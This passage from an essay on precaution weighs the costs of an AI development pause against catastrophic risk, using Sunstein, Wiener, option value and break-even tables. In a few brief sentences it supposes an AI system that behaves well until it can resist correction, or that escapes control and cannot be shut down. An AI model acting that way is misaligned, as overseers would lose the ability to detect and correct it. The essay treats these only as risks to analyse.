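The arithmetic is right, and AI resembles their systemic case more than their local one, since software copies itself and spreads across networks. But the argument is about risks that people take repeatedly. Suppose humanity already faces a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin from other causes, and that a new technology carries a single 1% chance of ruin and afterwards halves the yearly one. Over a century, the total chance of ruin is 9.5% without the technology and 5.8% with it. Refusing the technology would make ruin more likely as long as its single risk was below 4.9%, so a rule against any avoidable chance of ruin could increase the total chance.

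Sunstein remarks that two examples other writers had offered as suitable cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. This doesn't refute Taleb, who could reply that ruin might still come, but then no experience short of ruin could count against his argument.

The opposite complaint is that the arithmetic gives tiny probabilities too much influence. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any guaranteed good, it ranks some tiny chance of a large enough good higher. Under such a theory, someone could justify almost any sacrifice by pointing to a tiny chance of a large enough disaster.

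Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you have a ticket that guarantees one good year of life, and you can trade it for one that offers ten times as many years with a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 10,000 trades, you have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise you die at once. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used a sequence like this to show that every theory has an unattractive implication. Either you should take the last ticket, or you should refuse one of the trades even though the gain is huge and the added risk tiny, or each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

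Some people would ignore chances below a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. But whether a risk is ignored then depends on how someone divides it up. If 10,000 laboratories each add a 1-in-2-million chance of catastrophe, every one falls below a threshold of one in a million, yet together they add a chance of about 0.5%.

The probabilities in most arguments about AI are too large for the charge of fanaticism to have much force. The one-year pause that leads to 620,000 deaths would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 13,000. This is below Buffon's threshold, but it is not far from an American's yearly chance of dying on the road, about 1 in 8,500, and wearing a seat belt is not considered fanatical. The charge has more force against someone who defends a measure with serious downsides because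 it has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. It also has force when the stakes include everyone who might ever live.

### When nobody can undo the loss

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area, which can still be developed later, and developing it, which can't be undone. They found that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to develop than the average benefits suggest, even if they are not averse to risk. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

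In an invented example with two periods, nobody can withdraw a technology after its release. The technology yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80% chance of being safe and yielding a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of being unsafe and doing harm of 200.

| | Safe (80%) | Harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 110 | −190 | 50 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
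| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, then decide | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Waiting is better than releasing the technology now because it gives up only 10 in first-period benefits and lets people avoid an expected harm of 40. A comparison of only the first two rows would miss this and favor immediate release. The option value is the 40-point difference between the last two rows, and it comes entirely from learning. If there were only a one-in-four chance of finding out in time whether the technology is safe, waiting would be no better than releasing it immediately. Waiting would be worse if the first period's benefits were 50 instead of 10, because releasing now would then be worth 90.

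Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) explains why governments may want to act before they have proof that a danger is serious. They pay for a precaution they may never need, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that if transformative AI is possible, there is an overwhelming case for radical efforts to keep options open. One difficulty they discuss is that technology often moves faster than law.

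But Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if a government delays an oil project for five years, the oil is not available when it would have been. The point is far more serious when a restriction delays a medicine, because the deaths of people waiting for it are as irreversible as deaths in an AI disaster.

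He separates two reasons for treating some losses as special. One is option value, and the other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from others because neither money nor another species can replace what is lost. The second reason doesn't distinguish deaths during a delay from deaths in a catastrophe, since both are equally irreplaceable. Option value does distinguish them. When patients die during a pause, the survivors can end the pause, shorten the next one or decide never to repeat it, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to make such decisions.

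A pause can also close off choices if it becomes permanent or if a rival uses it to take control. In the example above, waiting is worth 80 if people can still release the technology afterwards. Waiting remains better than releasing now as long as the chance that they can never release it is below 37.5%. Some risk of a permanent pause therefore doesn't rule out waiting, but someone who thinks a pause is more likely than not to become permanent has a good argument against it.

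How unequal the losses are also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, extinction means the death of 8.2 billion people, as many as now die in about 132 years. These deaths are the same kind of harm as the deaths from delay, so an analyst can compare them. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes every later life that extinction prevents.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. When Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public a similar question in 2019, about a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, most disagreed with Parfit. More agreed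 when the question described a long and very good future for the survivors' descendants. Opinion is therefore too changeable for an analyst to treat either view as the public's.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that, on the impersonal view, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. He estimated that if people could eventually settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would lose at least 10¹⁴ potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

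By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. This is about 76,000 times smaller than the break-even figure for people alive today, and the charge of fanaticism does apply here. Nobody can tell whether a pause lowers the risk by one in a billion or raises it by the same amount. On the impersonal view, the number of people who die waiting hardly affects the answer, so the analyst has to ask whether a pause makes extinction, or a permanent halt, more or less likely overall. A thousand-year ban would forfeit only a millionth of a billion-year future, unless something else destroyed humanity in the meantime.

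### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a replacement for the strong precautionary principle he had rejected. He gave three reasons for taking special precautions against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of prevention come now and the benefits much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

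Sunstein has described weaker and stronger forms of this principle. In the weakest form, regulators count the expected loss from a catastrophe even if it is very unlikely, include its knock-on effects, and compare the total with the expected cost of precautions. In a stronger form, they also pay a premium for safety, as a homeowner pays an insurer more than the expected loss. In the strongest form, which he reserves for some cases of uncertainty, they eliminate the worst case.

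Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, or 2,000 if knock-on effects such as famine would double the toll. Under the weak form, regulators would then accept a precaution that causes 1,500 deaths but not one that causes 2,500. A 50% premium would raise the limit to 3,000 deaths, and they would accept both.

The principle would have the same fault as the one it replaced if regulators applied it only to the target risk. Suppose the precaution itself has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a different disaster of the same size. That adds 1,000 expected deaths, which cancels half the benefit, so the precaution that causes 1,500 other deaths is no longer acceptable under the weak form. Sunstein has discussed the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case where trying to remove a small chance of catastrophe created other grave risks.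 A worldwide halt to AI would raise the same problem if states enforced it by threatening one another.

Wiener took a similar position in 2020, arguing that extreme risks to all of civilisation provide the strongest case for precautions, but that analysts must still look for "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs".

### Dangers that happen only once

Unlike Sunstein, Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is people's inability to learn from experience, rather than their uncertainty.

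The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, such as a pasture or a fishery, because each user gains from taking more while everybody bears the damage. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture Wiener gave for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains that societies can overcome this kind of tragedy if they learn through experience to act together. Fishermen who have seen one stock collapse may agree on limits for the next, but nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

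How to respond to uncertainty depends on whether society could recover from the harm. Wiener thinks societies can handle even regional disasters with a mixture of prevention and learning. High uncertainty about a medical chatbot is therefore a reason to monitor it, but for a system that might permanently escape control, it can be a reason to stop.

Wiener adds that experts worry more than the public about these rare risks, whereas a vivid accident usually frightens the public more. If he is right, governments that wait for public demand would neglect such risks. But experts can overrate the dangers they study, and he warns that precautions against rare catastrophes also need careful analysis, or governments will choose the wrong priorities.

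Smaller failures might provide lessons before an AI catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face was a small failure that developers and governments could study, and Wiener recommends learning from near misses. But such lessons help only if large failures resemble small ones, and a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would provide no near misses.

The most recent work on this question, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions: From Climate to AI* (September 2026), recommends that governments regulate new technologies adaptively by default, updating the rules at regular intervals as evidence comes in. It appears to be the paper that Wiener (2026) lists in his curriculum vitae, under a slightly different title, as joint work with the legal scholar K. Arden Rowell.

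Evidence about extreme outcomes may come too late, so regulators need additional methods. The paper recommends that they specify the extreme outcomes they have in mind and then use scenario planning, in which officials work through imagined futures in detail, so that they can recognise these outcomes before they happen. Extreme outcomes include opportunities as well as risks, so regulators who followed this advice for AI would have to describe the cures that might be lost as carefully as the disaster they fear.

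The paper also covers people who react to a rule by evading it or turning against it. It recommends both preventing and preparing for these "reactive" risks, as climate policy does by cutting emissions and building flood defences. For AI, this could mean strengthening computer networks and stockpiling protective equipment while training is limited, in case the limit fails. Such preparation would be useful whichever forecast of AI proved right, although nobody can prepare for extinction.

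### What an analyst can still do

An analyst who lacks a trustworthy probability can still calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. Sunstein recommends this break-even method when regulators know only a range of values. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worthwhile because even the lowest benefit estimate exceeds the cost. The method fails when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap widely, as when a new technology's costs and benefits to society could each be anywhere from nothing to $900 billion.

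Forecasts of an AI catastrophe give a range, but not a reliable one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters, and months of discussion between the groups hardly narrowed the gap. The table uses both figures as the starting risk in the earlier example of a one-year pause, and shows what share of that risk the pause would have to remove to break even.

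| Deaths from the delay | Risk of 3% | Risk of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 620,000 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 6.2 million | 2.5% | 20% |
| 62 million | 25% | Impossible |

If a year of safety research removes 5% of the risk, an analyst who expects the pause to cause 620,000 deaths would find it worthwhile under either group's estimate of the risk. At 6.2 million deaths, the answer depends on which group is right, and at 62 million the pause is not worthwhile under either estimate.

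These shares assume that a pause reduces the risk. In the earlier example with a rival, the effect ranged from a reduction of 0.75 percentage points to an increase of the same size, depending on how much the pause helped the rival. When a pause could either raise or lower the risk, a break-even figure can't settle whether to pause, and reporting only the midpoint, here zero, would be misleading. The analyst should report both ends of the range and explain that the difference depends on the rival's response.

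The analyst can also compare the evidence for each catastrophe by the same standard, asking whether anything like it has happened and whether there is evidence that the choice between restricting and proceeding would change its likelihood.

| Catastrophe | Has anything like it happened? | Would the choice change it? |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of an AI system | Only small incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face | Pausing the training that caused an incident would prevent a repeat for a while; nobody has tested the effect on larger dangers |
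| A less careful rival builds a dangerous system first | Not with AI; the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after the United States stopped | Uncertain, because Chinese developers rely partly on American progress |
| A plague kills a large share of humanity for lack of better AI | Natural plagues have; engineered ones have not | Doubtful, because the same AI could help attackers |
| A pause never ends | Some national restrictions have lasted decades: Italy closed its last nuclear plants in 1990 and has not opened one since | Only a pause could cause it, but no worldwide pause on a technology this valuable has been tried |

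Plague is by far the best-documented danger, but the claim that restricting AI would make it worse is weak. Loss of control has a much thinner record, though the incidents are recent and involve the kind of system that a restriction would cover. On present evidence, loss of control is somewhat better supported than the catastrophes that restriction might cause or worsen, of which the danger from a rival that keeps developing AI comes closest. The case for proceeding would be stronger if a large vaccine advance depended on a frontier model, or if there were proof that a rival was continuing at full speed during a pause. A serious incident in which a developer could not shut down its own system would strengthen the case for restriction.
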